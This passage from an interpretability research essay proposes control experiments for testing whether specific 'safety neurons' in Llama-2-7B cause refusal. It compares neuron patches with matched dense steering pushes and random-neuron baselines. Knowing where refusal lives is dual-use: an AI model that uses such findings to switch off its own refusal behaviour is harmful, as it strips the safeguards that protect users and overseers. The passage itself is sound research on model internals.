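The same comparison should be possible with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. They also found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as SAE features do. Refusal may need many more neurons than subject-verb agreement, but researchers can test this without training an SAE.

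If an intervention changes the activation of neuron i by Δmᵢ, the chosen neurons in one MLP block change the residual stream by

Δx = Δm₁v₁ + Δm₂v₂ + …

where the v's are their value vectors. A fair dense push would have the same length as Δx and enter at the same layer and tokens. For Chen and colleagues' 20,000 safety neurons, which lie in many layers, the dense push would need to match the length separately in each layer. Researchers should measure Δx where the neurons write to the stream, before later layers react.

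To match the subspace, the dense push would have to be limited to combinations of the chosen neurons' value vectors. If 20,000 neurons were spread evenly over Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, each layer would have 625, and their value vectors would span at most 15% of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so the restriction would be meaningful. But if one layer contained more than 4,096 safety neurons, their value vectors could span the whole residual stream, and the restriction would have no effect in that layer.

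Random neurons would need to produce a change of the same length as the claimed neurons do, which might mean scaling up their effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) is a useful example because it uses random directions that match an intervention's effect on both the length and the angle of the residual stream. The neuron test would also need replacement values other than zero, new prompts, a coherence check and two judges.

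Unlike a fixed dense push, Chen's patches vary with each prompt. If they worked better, the reason might be this variation rather than the choice of neurons. A second dense push could also vary, by copying the safety-trained model's position along the refusal direction at each token. If patching the neurons still worked better at the same size and in the same layers, that would be much stronger evidence that those particular neurons matter.
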